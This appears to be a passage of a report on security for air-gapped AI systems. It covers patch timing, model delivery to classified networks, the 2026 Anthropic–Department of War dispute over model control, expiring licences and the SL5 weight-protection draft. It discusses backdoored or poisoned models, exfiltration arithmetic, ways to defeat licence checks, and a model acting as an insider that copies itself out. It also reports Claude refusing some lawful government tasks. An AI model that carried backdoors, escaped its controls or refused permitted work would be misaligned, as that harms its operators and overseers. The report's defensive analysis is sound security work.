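Attackers made many attempts to exploit the flaws in that first week. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported mass activity soon after the release, and GreyNoise had recorded 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses by 28 October. Only two attempts succeeded on GreyNoise's vulnerable servers, both from the same address. This explains why SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported at about the same time that large-scale attacks had not happened. The flaws were hard to exploit, but skilled attackers succeeded. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell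 breach hits US government-linked network*, described a campaign against targets in four countries that compromised 24 firewalls.

An isolated site's own PHP pages were in much less danger, because nobody on the internet could connect to them. But the outside team's computers are connected to the internet and handle every delivery, so the team should have patched them the same day.

Many operators lost that day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the right package and how to tell that it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The team outside an air-gapped site can answer the first question only if it has an up-to-date list of everything installed inside.

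On 23 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that a related PHP flaw could again let an attacker run code. A site may therefore need its emergency route twice in five weeks.

There are few overall figures on how many flaws AI tools find, but judging by the PHP case, these tools appear to affect isolated sites in two ways. First, more discoveries mean more patches in each batch, and so more testing. Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation is getting more bug reports with about the same number of contributors. Second, old software becomes riskier to leave unpatched, since a bug that nobody could exploit in 2024 may now be exploitable.

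### What a delay can protect against

Updates can also do damage. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, so customers who waited even a day before installing it would have been protected.

Attackers also hijack releases. In late April 2026, a criminal group put a program that steals login details into a release of lightning, a popular Python library for training models, according to the technology blog Saltdata. The same group had attacked LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to language models, in March. An AI team could easily have either library on its import list. People usually notice hijacked packages within hours or days, so a short wait before importing a release helps here too.

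Some malicious releases go undetected for much longer. In 2024 an attacker added a backdoor to xz, a compression tool used in most versions of Linux, after spending years gaining the maintainer's trust. The first version with the backdoor came out on 24 February, and an engineer exposed it on 29 March, 34 days later. The malicious SolarWinds updates of 2020 went unnoticed for about nine months.

The latency model roughly estimates how much protection ordinary delays would have provided. The table shows the chance that someone would have found the problem before the bad release reached a site that used the software and always took the newest version.

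| Release | Time until discovery | Weekly batches | Monthly batches | Quarterly batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| xz, 2024 | 34 days | 0% | 20% | 73% |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About 9 months | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Slow batches are a poor form of quarantine because the wait depends on when a release happens to come out. With quarterly batches, one release may get in after ten days and another after 100. If a site wants others to try a release first, it should set a minimum age, such as two weeks for anything that doesn't fix a serious flaw, and then run batches as often as it can. A two-week wait would have stopped the CrowdStrike update and probably most hijacked packages, but not xz. A wait long enough to stop SolarWinds would leave the site without patches for most of a year.

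Waiting also works only if someone else installs the release first and checks it closely. That is a fair assumption for Windows or a popular Python library, but a weaker one for a combination of GPU driver, kernel and inference server that only a few sites run. For model weights, keeping them outside the air gap for a month gives researchers time to find ordinary faults, but they are unlikely to find a backdoor that activates on a particular date.

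### Which flaws an attacker can still reach

The figures on fast exploitation come mostly from systems that attackers can reach over the internet. Isolation keeps out nearly all of those attackers, which is the best argument for accepting slower updates. The argument doesn't cover every flaw, because some can still be exploited through documents and models brought in from outside, or by people who work inside.

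| Where the flaw is | Who could use it at an isolated site | How much isolation helps |
|---|---|---|
| A web page on the inside network | An insider, or malware that is already inside | A lot |
| A document reader or indexer | Anyone who can get a document onto the import list | Hardly at all |
| The program that loads models | Anyone who can tamper with a model before import | Hardly at all |
| The import station's scanner | Anyone who can get any file onto a drive | Hardly at all |
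| The operating system, for users who have logged in | Any insider, or an AI agent with permission to run commands | Hardly at all |

An AI assistant makes the second row more important, because staff tend to give it many documents from elsewhere. An attacker can use a malicious PDF in a knowledge pack to attack the indexer without ever connecting to the network. Converting documents to a simpler format at the boundary reduces this risk and gives staff more time to patch the indexer.

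A Linux kernel flaw that became public in late April 2026 shows why the last row matters. According to Saltdata, the flaw had existed for nine years, and a 732-byte program could use it to give any ordinary user full control of the machine. An insider could type in a program that short by hand, bypassing guards and import stations. The fix could wait for the next batch at a site with two trusted administrators, but it should go in much sooner at a laboratory where hundreds of researchers share one machine.

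A site can often protect itself before the patch arrives, for example by turning off a feature or blocking a file type. This may take only a few lines of instructions, which someone can read over the phone to a colleague inside, who types them in. Staff still have to check where the instructions came from, but the instructions can cross the air gap in minutes and don't need to be scanned.

### Deadlines and audits

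The US power grid has the clearest patching deadlines for equipment of this kind. NERC's *CIP-007-6*, a standard for the more important grid systems, requires operators to evaluate newly released security patches at least every 35 days. They then have 35 days after each evaluation to apply the relevant patches or write a dated plan for reducing the risk another way. Up to 70 days can therefore pass between a patch's release and any action.

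This patching requirement applies to medium-impact systems even if they are air-gapped. Monthly batches would meet the 70-day limit because the longest delay would be 40 days. With quarterly batches, about a third of patches would take more than 70 days to arrive, and the operator would need a mitigation plan for each one.

The plan must include a timetable, but the standard sets no maximum length, and a senior manager or delegate can approve an extension. This flexibility is sensible for a turbine controller that can't be restarted until the next planned shutdown, but it also lets an operator go a long time without installing a patch and still comply.

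A post on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, criticises the rule for applying the same 35 days whether a patch fixes a high-risk flaw or one that poses no risk. The criticism is fair, because 70 days is far too long to leave a flaw in the import station's scanner, and the paperwork is a waste of time for a flaw in a feature that nobody uses. *Security Patch Management*, from Texas RE, the body that oversees grid reliability in most of Texas, presents the rule as protection against supply-chain attacks. Patching does close holes in other companies' software, but it can also let in a hijacked release, so a site needs the signature and age checks as well.

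Other authorities set deadlines by risk. A 2021 CISA directive gave civilian federal agencies two weeks by default to fix newly discovered flaws that attackers were already exploiting, including on systems without an internet connection. It exempted national security systems, which include most of the classified networks that run AI. In the 2023 version of Australia's Essential Eight, a set of basic security measures, the lower levels allowed a month to patch the operating systems of servers that don't face the internet, but 48 hours for servers that do if the flaw was critical or a working attack existed. Setting deadlines by exposure in this way suits an isolated site better, although the site also has to allow for flaws that an imported file could exploit.

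There is little public evidence on how well isolated networks keep up with updates, partly because their owners don't publish it. In December 2018 the Pentagon's inspector general reported on classified networks holding technical information about missile defence. Officials at three of the five places the auditors visited had not consistently fixed known flaws, one of which dated from 1990. The audit is old and the sample small, but these were important networks with strict rules, and slow delivery of updates can't explain a flaw that went unfixed for decades.

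### How old a model is when it arrives

For new models, the delays in the public record are much longer than ten days.

| Model | Public release | Arrival on a classified network | Delay | The developer's next release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Microsoft's isolated cloud for US intelligence, May 2024 | Nearly 14 months | GPT-4o, May 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Palantir's platform for Secret data, November 2024 | Under 5 months | An improved version, October 2024 |
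| o3 | April 2025 | The Venado supercomputer, by late August 2025 | At most 4.5 months | GPT-5, August 2025 |

Each of the three models had a successor on the open market by the end of the month it arrived. The dates are approximate because they come from announcements, and an organisation may start using a model before announcing it. Microsoft said only that its model was based on GPT-4, and if it was a later variant, the delay was shorter. All three were also first installations, which required setting up and approving the whole system, so a second model on the same system should take less time. The delays got shorter after 2024, but three cases are too few to establish a trend.

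The faster models improve, the more a delay matters. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in 2025 that the length of software tasks the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months in the latest part of that period. Progress hasn't slowed since. If the newest model can handle tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, a model from six months earlier would manage tasks of about four and a half hours at the slower rate and just under three at the faster one. Sites that use open-weight models lag further, because these models usually trail the best closed ones by some months.

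The age of a model in service depends on how old it was when it arrived and how long the site has kept it. If models are four months old when they arrive and the site replaces them once a year, the one in service ages from four months to 16, with an average of ten. Cutting the delivery delay to one month would lower the average to seven months. Keeping the four-month delay but replacing the model every three months would lower it to five and a half. A site with an old model may therefore gain more from updating more often than from speeding up each delivery.

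For some jobs, the model's age hardly matters. In GE Vernova's power plant assistant, ordinary code traces the signals and the model mostly explains the result, so a model twice as capable might not help engineers much. Delay does the most harm in work where newer models are clearly better, such as writing software or looking for security flaws, especially when an adversary can use the latest model on the day it comes out.

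### The Pentagon's 30-day target

In a strategy memo dated 9 January 2026, the secretary of the US Defense Department, now called the Department of War (2026), wrote that the department can't work with models that are "months or years old". He told its chief AI office to arrange deliveries with vendors so that it can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The department must also make this a main criterion for future model purchases.

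The memo doesn't explicitly apply the 30-day figure to classified networks. It calls for rapid updates "across all echelons", which normally refers to levels of command. GenAI.mil, a separate project in the memo, is to give three million staff access to leading models at every classification level, but the memo sets no 30-day figure for it.

Under the latency model, an isolated network with monthly batches and a ten-day pipeline would receive only two-thirds of new models within the 30-day target. To meet the target every time with that pipeline, a site would need a batch at least every 20 days, or a special delivery for each model. Vendors could help by sending the weights before the public release, much as the PHP Foundation gave large web hosts its fixes early. Approval and testing could then start before the 30-day period began.

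Most public results concern the unclassified version of GenAI.mil. In June, ChatGPT was expected to launch there in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'*). It arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Grok joined the same day, and Gemini was already there (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

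This was the first launch of a product, so it doesn't show how long the department takes to replace one model version with the next. But ChatGPT took months to reach an unclassified portal, even though no one had to carry it across an air gap. The memo addresses this delay with a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law, and with faster acceptance of security approvals already given elsewhere in the department. These measures would probably save more time than any new transfer equipment.

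They also carry a risk. The secretary wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be true of a drafting assistant whose work people check, but it is much harder to defend for an agent that can run commands on a classified network. A month of testing might reveal a serious fault in the agent, and nobody outside the network can help if one appears later.

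There seem to be no public figures on how often the department meets the 30-day target for classified networks. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported in September on a fast-tracked change of supplier and early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. If the department tunes every new version before using it, tuning will also take up part of the 30 days.

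### Sorting updates by urgency

A site needs more than one speed. The times below are suggestions for a site with an air-gapped AI system and a small team.

| Class | What belongs in it | Route | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Notices of stolen keys; exploited flaws in anything that opens incoming files; flaws that someone inside is already using | A single disc, or the diode if there is one, with two approvers and a short test | 2 days |
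| Next batch | Other serious flaws; malware signatures; corrected safety procedures | The normal weekly or monthly batch | 30 days |
| Held | Routine patches and driver updates | The first batch after a minimum age of two weeks | 90 days |
| On merit | New model weights | A separate delivery, with full acceptance tests | A decision every three months |

To choose a class, staff should ask whether an incoming file, an ordinary user or an AI agent could trigger the flaw. If so, isolation offers little protection. If only someone connecting from the internet could trigger it, the patch can usually wait, even if the press calls the flaw catastrophic. Most isolated sites would have put the October PHP fixes in the next batch, while the outside team would have installed them on its own computers immediately.

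The publisher's sense of urgency is useful but not decisive. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reported on a related flaw that did not get an emergency patch. A publisher must consider all its users, most of them on the internet, and can't know that one site feeds thousands of outside documents to the affected program every week.

New weights get their own class because they are large, take the longest to test and rarely fix anything urgent. If the old model has a dangerous fault, the site can restrict what it does or switch it off while the new one goes through testing.

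An emergency route that nobody has used may turn out to take two weeks. A site can test it twice a year by sending in a harmless file without warning and recording when each person finishes their step. It can find its real value of d by keeping the same records for ordinary batches.

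## Who controls a model once it is behind the gap?

Staff at an isolated site decide which updates come in, so they also decide how long an old model stays. Up to three parties share control of that model: the developer that trained it, the host that runs the computers (often a cloud company), and the operator that uses it. In 2026, a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War led two courts to examine what each party can do.

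### The dispute

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Department of War has used a dedicated version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop those limits. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, then told his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It did so on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

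The department depended heavily on the model by then. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among its uses. The military also relied on Claude to choose targets in its campaign against Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. Before the break, tools from OpenAI, Google and xAI were not yet running on the military's classified networks, Scientific American reported, so the department had no quick replacement.

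### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

The department first argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company, wrote in a memo that it might do so "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a declaration to the court on 17 March, he called this reasonably likely.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, denied it in a sworn declaration the same month. He wrote that the company has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and that its staff can't log in to a department system to modify the model, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). Anthropic could supply an update only if the government and its cloud provider approved. The Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) reported that the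 company made the same case in a 96-page appeal filing on 22 April.

A later declaration by Ramasamy, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites throughout its order, explains how a new version gets into service:

1. Anthropic trains the model and hands it to the department or one of its main contractors.
2. The cloud provider and the department test it, partly with prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.
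3. The department approves the model and puts it into service.
4. From then on the model is static. Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software, so any change means training a replacement and starting again at step 1.

Claude Gov also has a monitor that scores prompts for risk. It can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts.

The department offered no evidence against this account. Michael's second declaration, a week after his first, discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". Ramasamy's employer had an interest in the outcome, but the department runs these systems and could have contradicted him if he was wrong. It had also audited its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes and didn't claim to have found any.

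A developer can send a shutdown command only through some path into the isolated network, but a fault planted before delivery can take effect without one.

### What a vendor might put into the next version

The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged update. At a March hearing, government lawyer Eric Hamilton said the worry was that Anthropic would "manipulate the software" if it objected to the department's actions, the Washington Examiner reported. Later filings called this "model poisoning".

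The date-triggered SilentCall backdoor showed that this worry has a sound technical basis. A developer controls all of a model's training, so it could hide a behaviour more easily than any outsider could. Judge Lin correctly found that the government had offered no evidence that the department's tests would miss a planted vulnerability, but published research on backdoors gives good reason to doubt that tests alone would catch one.

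This applies to every developer, which is a problem for the government. It conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on trust. Anthropic replied that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the department's terms instead of arguing in public. That is a fair point about the company's leaders, but it doesn't rule out a rogue employee. The government's own conduct also weakens its case. According to news reports cited in the order, the National Security Agency began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April, weeks after the designation.

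Refusals that a developer openly trains into a model are a more ordinary problem. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this. On an isolated network, a similar fix could take weeks or months. Before approval, an operator can test the model for refusals on the operator's own lawful tasks. If the model refuses none of 600 varied tasks, the true refusal rate for tasks of that kind is probably below 0.5%, but the test can't cover operations that nobody has imagined yet.

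Contract limits can cause uncertainty even if the developer can't enforce them technically. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later confirmed that the company had no objection, and nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop it. Still, a commander might reasonably hesitate to rely on a tool whose maker may dispute its use partway through an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Judge Lin had given this "operational uncertainty" too little weight. Thayer works for a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government.

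This uncertainty is a good reason to negotiate clearer terms or buy from someone else, but a much weaker one for labeling a company a potential saboteur.

### How the courts ruled

The two courts reached opposite results within a month. On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process, and that the designation broke the law it was based on. She also wrote that the department is free to choose another AI supplier.

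On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court was reviewing the designation under the other law, which defines the risk more broadly.

| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
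| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Main reasoning | The law is aimed at covert attacks, not open disagreement over a contract | The department had good reason to doubt that Claude would work as it needed |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion lawful |

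The wording explains only part of the difference. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's majority opinion, gave more weight to the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. He noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing government tasks, and that the argument over the overseas operation had left the department unsure what to expect. His reasoning doesn't depend on Anthropic having access to the deployed model.

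A developer therefore can't count on winning such a case just by proving that it has no kill switch. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Since every large model is somewhat unpredictable, a future government could use the same argument against another supplier. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress had described the threats it meant.

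Both laws allow a designation only if less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. In May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the department could have stopped doing business with the company, while the government's lawyer said it had needed to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). That claim of urgency is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's decision to keep using Claude for up to six months.

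On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases. The department's exclusion of Anthropic stands despite the California ruling unless the full court reverses this panel too or the Supreme Court steps in.

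### What each side loses

Hegseth's six-month transition shows how independent an operator is of its supplier. His department could keep running the supplier's model on classified networks after publicly breaking with the supplier. A customer using a developer's own cloud could have lost access the same day.

That independence decreases over time. Anthropic can't take the installed model back, but it can decline to provide the next one. If rival models keep improving, the department's copy falls further behind each month. The department also has to find faults without help from the people who know the model best.

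The host has power over a model because it can turn off the machines the model runs on, and a classified cloud needs the cloud company's security-cleared staff to keep it working. An operator worried about a remote kill switch should therefore check its hosting contract as well as its model contract. An operator that owns the computers and employs the administrators avoids this dependence, but it has to do all the work itself.

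The developer gives up even more control, including the ability to see misuse. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes Anthropic's usage policy for the department as a purely contractual limit, which the company can't enforce technologically. If somebody used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably find out only from the customer, a leak or the press.

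The developer also can't fix a harmful behaviour quickly. Suppose researchers discover a phrase that makes an AI agent delete files. The developer could start blocking the phrase on its own servers within hours. For the isolated copy, it can only warn the operator, who might add a filter or turn off the agent's tools. A corrected model still has to go through training, testing and approval. If the developer decides that the old model is too dangerous to use, it can ask the operator to delete it but can't check that the operator has done so.

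A contract can restore a little of this control to the developer. The developer could send signed fault notices by the same emergency route as revocation notices, and the operator could agree to respond within two days by restricting the model, switching it off or recording why it must stay in use. The operator could also send out a reviewed monthly count of failures and policy breaches, without the prompts. The developer would still have to trust that count, so this works best where an inspector with the right clearance can examine the logs behind the gap.

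### Two other ways to divide control

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on 28 February, the day after the break with Anthropic. The department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said the agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The models run only in the cloud, not on equipment in the field. OpenAI keeps control of its own safeguards, including classifiers, which are small models that screen requests and answers, and some of its security-cleared staff stay involved. Amodei dismissed the reported safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

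As written, these terms give OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic had, because Claude Gov's monitor only records scores, while a classifier can stop an answer. If OpenAI can update its classifiers, it could also change what they block after the model is in service. The department apparently accepted this from a supplier that had agreed to "all lawful purposes", which suggests that it cared more about the contract wording and the relationship than about the supplier's ability to interfere.

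It is less clear how these terms work on an isolated network. New classifiers have to cross the boundary like any other update, unless cleared staff build them inside. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement who approves a new classifier, or who can overrule one that blocks a lawful request during an emergency. An operator should settle both questions before relying on such a system.

The June 2026 offer from Palantir and NVIDIA gives the operator much more control, because agencies keep the weights they have customised. No developer can take those weights away or stop the agency from adjusting them. The agency can also retrain the model to remove refusals that interfere with its work.

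The agency then becomes responsible for the model's behaviour. If its training makes the model worse at admitting uncertainty, for example, the agency has to notice and fix this itself. Owning the customised weights doesn't remove a backdoor in the original ones. The agency may still need Palantir's software and NVIDIA's drivers, so a dispute with either company could leave it with a working model on an unsupported system.

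| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's stated terms | Palantir and NVIDIA offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the model | Anthropic trains a replacement; the host and the department must approve it | OpenAI supplies new versions and controls its safeguards | The agency |
| Who can see how people use it | The department | The department, and probably OpenAI's cleared staff to some extent | The agency |
| Can the developer block a request? | Only through what the model learned in training | Yes, with a classifier | Only through what the original model learned in training |
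| If the supplier leaves | The installed model keeps working, with no new versions | The cloud service could end with the contract | The agency keeps its weights but may lose software support |

The right choice depends mainly on which failure the operator fears most. For a document assistant, losing access for a week is an inconvenience, and OpenAI's continued involvement could be useful. But if the system has to work during a war or a blackout, the operator has good reason to want the weights, machines and trained staff in-house, even if the model is somewhat less capable.

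### Licences that lapse

A licence with an expiry date could give the developer some control without access to the network. The developer signs a licence file naming the model, the site and a final date. The inference server checks the file every day and stops serving the model after that date unless someone has brought in a new licence. Signed update files also have expiry dates, but an expired update file blocks only new installations, not a model already in use.

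The developer can make each licence renewal conditional, perhaps on installing a fix or reporting serious misuse. If it decides a model is unsafe, it can stop renewing the licence. The model then shuts down at every site that enforces the licence check, even if no warning reaches the site.

However, a site that has lost contact with the outside world looks the same to the check as one whose developer has refused to renew. Suppose the developer signs a new licence every 30 days and each one takes ten days to reach the inside network. Just before a new licence arrives, the current one is 40 days old. These are the results for three licence lengths:

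| Licence length | Longest a withdrawn model keeps running after its last licence is signed | Shortest time before shutdown if deliveries stop |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 60 days | 20 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | 50 days |
| 365 days | 365 days | 325 days |

A short licence lets the developer withdraw a dangerous model sooner, but it also shuts down a healthy model sooner when deliveries fail. An inward data diode could deliver a new licence every hour and remove most of the 40-day gap between the last two columns. The tradeoff would remain, because a seven-day licence would still run out during an eight-day break in the link.

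Expiry dates have disabled important systems by accident. On 6 December 2018, millions of O2 customers in Britain lost mobile data for much of a day because a certificate had expired in network software made by Ericsson. Engineers could reach the equipment and replace the software, but an isolated site might have to wait for a courier to deliver the fix.

A determined operator can also defeat the check. The weights themselves don't expire, so an administrator can set back the clock, remove the check or load the weights into a different inference server. The developer can make this harder by encrypting the weights and using secure hardware that releases the key only while the licence is valid. But the operator still has physical control of the machine, and a government with a national laboratory could probably break in. A licence is therefore more useful for reminding an honest operator to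 review a model than for stopping a hostile operator from using it.

A licence that expires also raises a legal problem when the customer is military. It is close to the shutdown that Michael feared, even if both sides agree to the date in advance. The D.C. Circuit accepted openly disclosed restrictions as part of the case for excluding Anthropic, so a developer has reason to worry that a future secretary would treat an expiry date the same way.

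A gentler design would avoid much of this. Staff would get a warning 30 days before the licence lapses. When it lapsed, the model would lose its riskiest abilities, such as running commands, but could still answer questions. Two named officials could restore full service for a fixed period by recording a reason, which the developer would receive later. NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU between virtual machines already works similarly, reducing performance in stages when it has no valid licence.

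The emergency override has to work entirely inside the network, because the emergency may have cut the site off, so the developer can't stop a customer from using it every time the licence lapses. The developer can only find out afterwards, if the customer sends the records, and refuse to supply another model.

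## Should AI developers air-gap their own frontier models?

Operators of isolated systems worry mostly about what comes in, but a company that trains a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, also has to keep the weights from getting out. Anyone who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring, and the developer could never recover the copy. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose that developers put their most sensitive models on an isolated network, with the weights in a more tightly guarded area inside it.

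### Where "Security Level 5" comes from

The name comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report in which RAND (2024) defined five levels of protection after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The report lists 38 distinct attack methods, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Level 1 stops amateurs, Level 3 deals with criminal syndicates and insiders, and Level 5 is for a developer that a state has made a priority target.

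RAND concentrated on weights because they are valuable and comparatively easy to guard. A thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model, and the weights may reveal the architecture. Weights fill terabytes, so they are hard to copy unnoticed, whereas an engineer could memorize the architecture.

RAND also assumed that customers would need constant online access to these models, which makes isolation difficult. Thiergart and colleagues consider a developer close to automating AI research, whose best model earns more by doing research inside the company than by serving customers. Unlike a public chatbot, such a model could run on a network with no outside connection. If the developer later released the model, a copy of the weights would have to leave that network, and the copy would be only as safe as the servers it went to.

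### Who the draft is meant to stop

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, published version 0.1 of the draft a year later. It wants developers to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to, so this version concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though according to the draft this doesn't mean they endorse all of it.

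The attacker it describes is equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything publicly known, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. It is fair to doubt that any company could protect files it uses every day from such an attack. Thiergart and colleagues aim only for defences that "could plausibly thwart" it.

They also treat the model as a possible insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out. Many of the same defences would help, but this version has none designed for a misbehaving model.

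### The isolated network and its Weight Enclaves

The SL5 Network has no connection to any outside network. The developer trains and uses its models there. Every computer on the network must be in a Red Zone, a shielded area built to the standards for rooms where US agencies handle secret intelligence. Red Zones allow no wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

The Weight Enclaves are inside this network and hold the protected weights and every system that reads them directly. These systems include training, inference and interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings. Only code that the developer has tested and signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively.

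The rest of the network is more relaxed, so that AI agents can run experiments on code no human has fully reviewed. Suppose a developer wants its best model to test a new training method:

1. A program on the wider network sends the request into the enclave.
2. The model, running inside the enclave, writes the code for an experiment.
3. The code leaves the enclave over a deliberately slow link.
4. A confined machine on the wider network runs the experiment, perhaps on a much smaller model.
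5. The results go back into the enclave, and the model plans the next experiment.

The weights stay in place throughout. Each enclave must occupy a single site, and enclaves at different sites can't have a direct network connection to each other. If a transfer is too big for the slow link, staff must carry it on encrypted physical media.

The draft calls both the network and the enclaves "air-gapped", but it uses the term more loosely than the standard definition, because requests and answers pass automatically between an enclave and the wider network. The network can also span several cities over encrypted links. Each link needs at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. This is sensible, but the isolation still depends partly on the encryption, because an attacker may be able to reach a long-distance cable.

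### How a bandwidth cap protects the weights

Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave, so an attacker who took over the software couldn't raise the limit. The draft doesn't set a figure, but at 1 megabit per second, for example, one terabyte would take about 93 days to get out.

The cap slows a theft even if nobody notices it, and it makes noticing more likely because a thief who used the whole link would block the developer's own traffic. A thief who used a tenth of the link to stay hidden would need about two and a half years to copy the model, which would probably be out of date by then.

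The developer has to add up how much data can leave by every route. If three enclaves held the same model, a thief could take a different third from each and finish in 31 days. Physical media are much faster, because an ordinary solid-state drive can copy a terabyte in about 33 minutes. The draft therefore strongly emphasises requiring two people to authorise any operation on protected weights.

### When the weights are too small, or the outputs too large

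The cap rests on an assumption that Thiergart and colleagues state openly: the weights must be much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. If they aren't, the draft calls for "alternative controls" but doesn't specify any. Compression and small models both weaken the assumption, as these examples show:

| Weights | Size | Time to leave at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 671 billion parameters, two bytes each | 1.34 TB | 124 days |
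| 671 billion parameters, four bits each | 340 GB | 31 days |
| 120 billion parameters, four bits each | 60 GB | 5.6 days |
| 7 billion parameters, four bits each | 4 GB | 9 hours |

Compressing the largest model to four bits per parameter cuts the time needed to copy it out by three-quarters, and a thief might well accept the slight loss of quality. The thief would have to run the compression inside the enclave, where only signed code is supposed to run, unless the developer already kept a compressed copy there for faster inference.

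RAND expected frontier models to keep growing, which would make the cap more effective. But useful models can get smaller, as the researchers at the Bonn hospital noted. If a small model becomes dangerous enough to need Level 5 protection, the cap may have to be so low that the model is hard to use.

Outputs are growing as well. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids move, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second, or about 200 bytes of text, together they would produce 16 megabits per second. A link fast enough to carry that output could transfer a terabyte out in less than six days.

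Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping most of this text inside the enclave. The developer could strip out the model's reasoning and pass on only the answers, combine many results into one, or send out a general plan for weaker models to follow. If nine-tenths of the text were reasoning, removing it would cut the traffic to 1.6 megabits per second and increase the time needed to transfer a terabyte to 58 days. However, reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to catch it misbehaving, so the monitoring systems would have to move into the enclave too.

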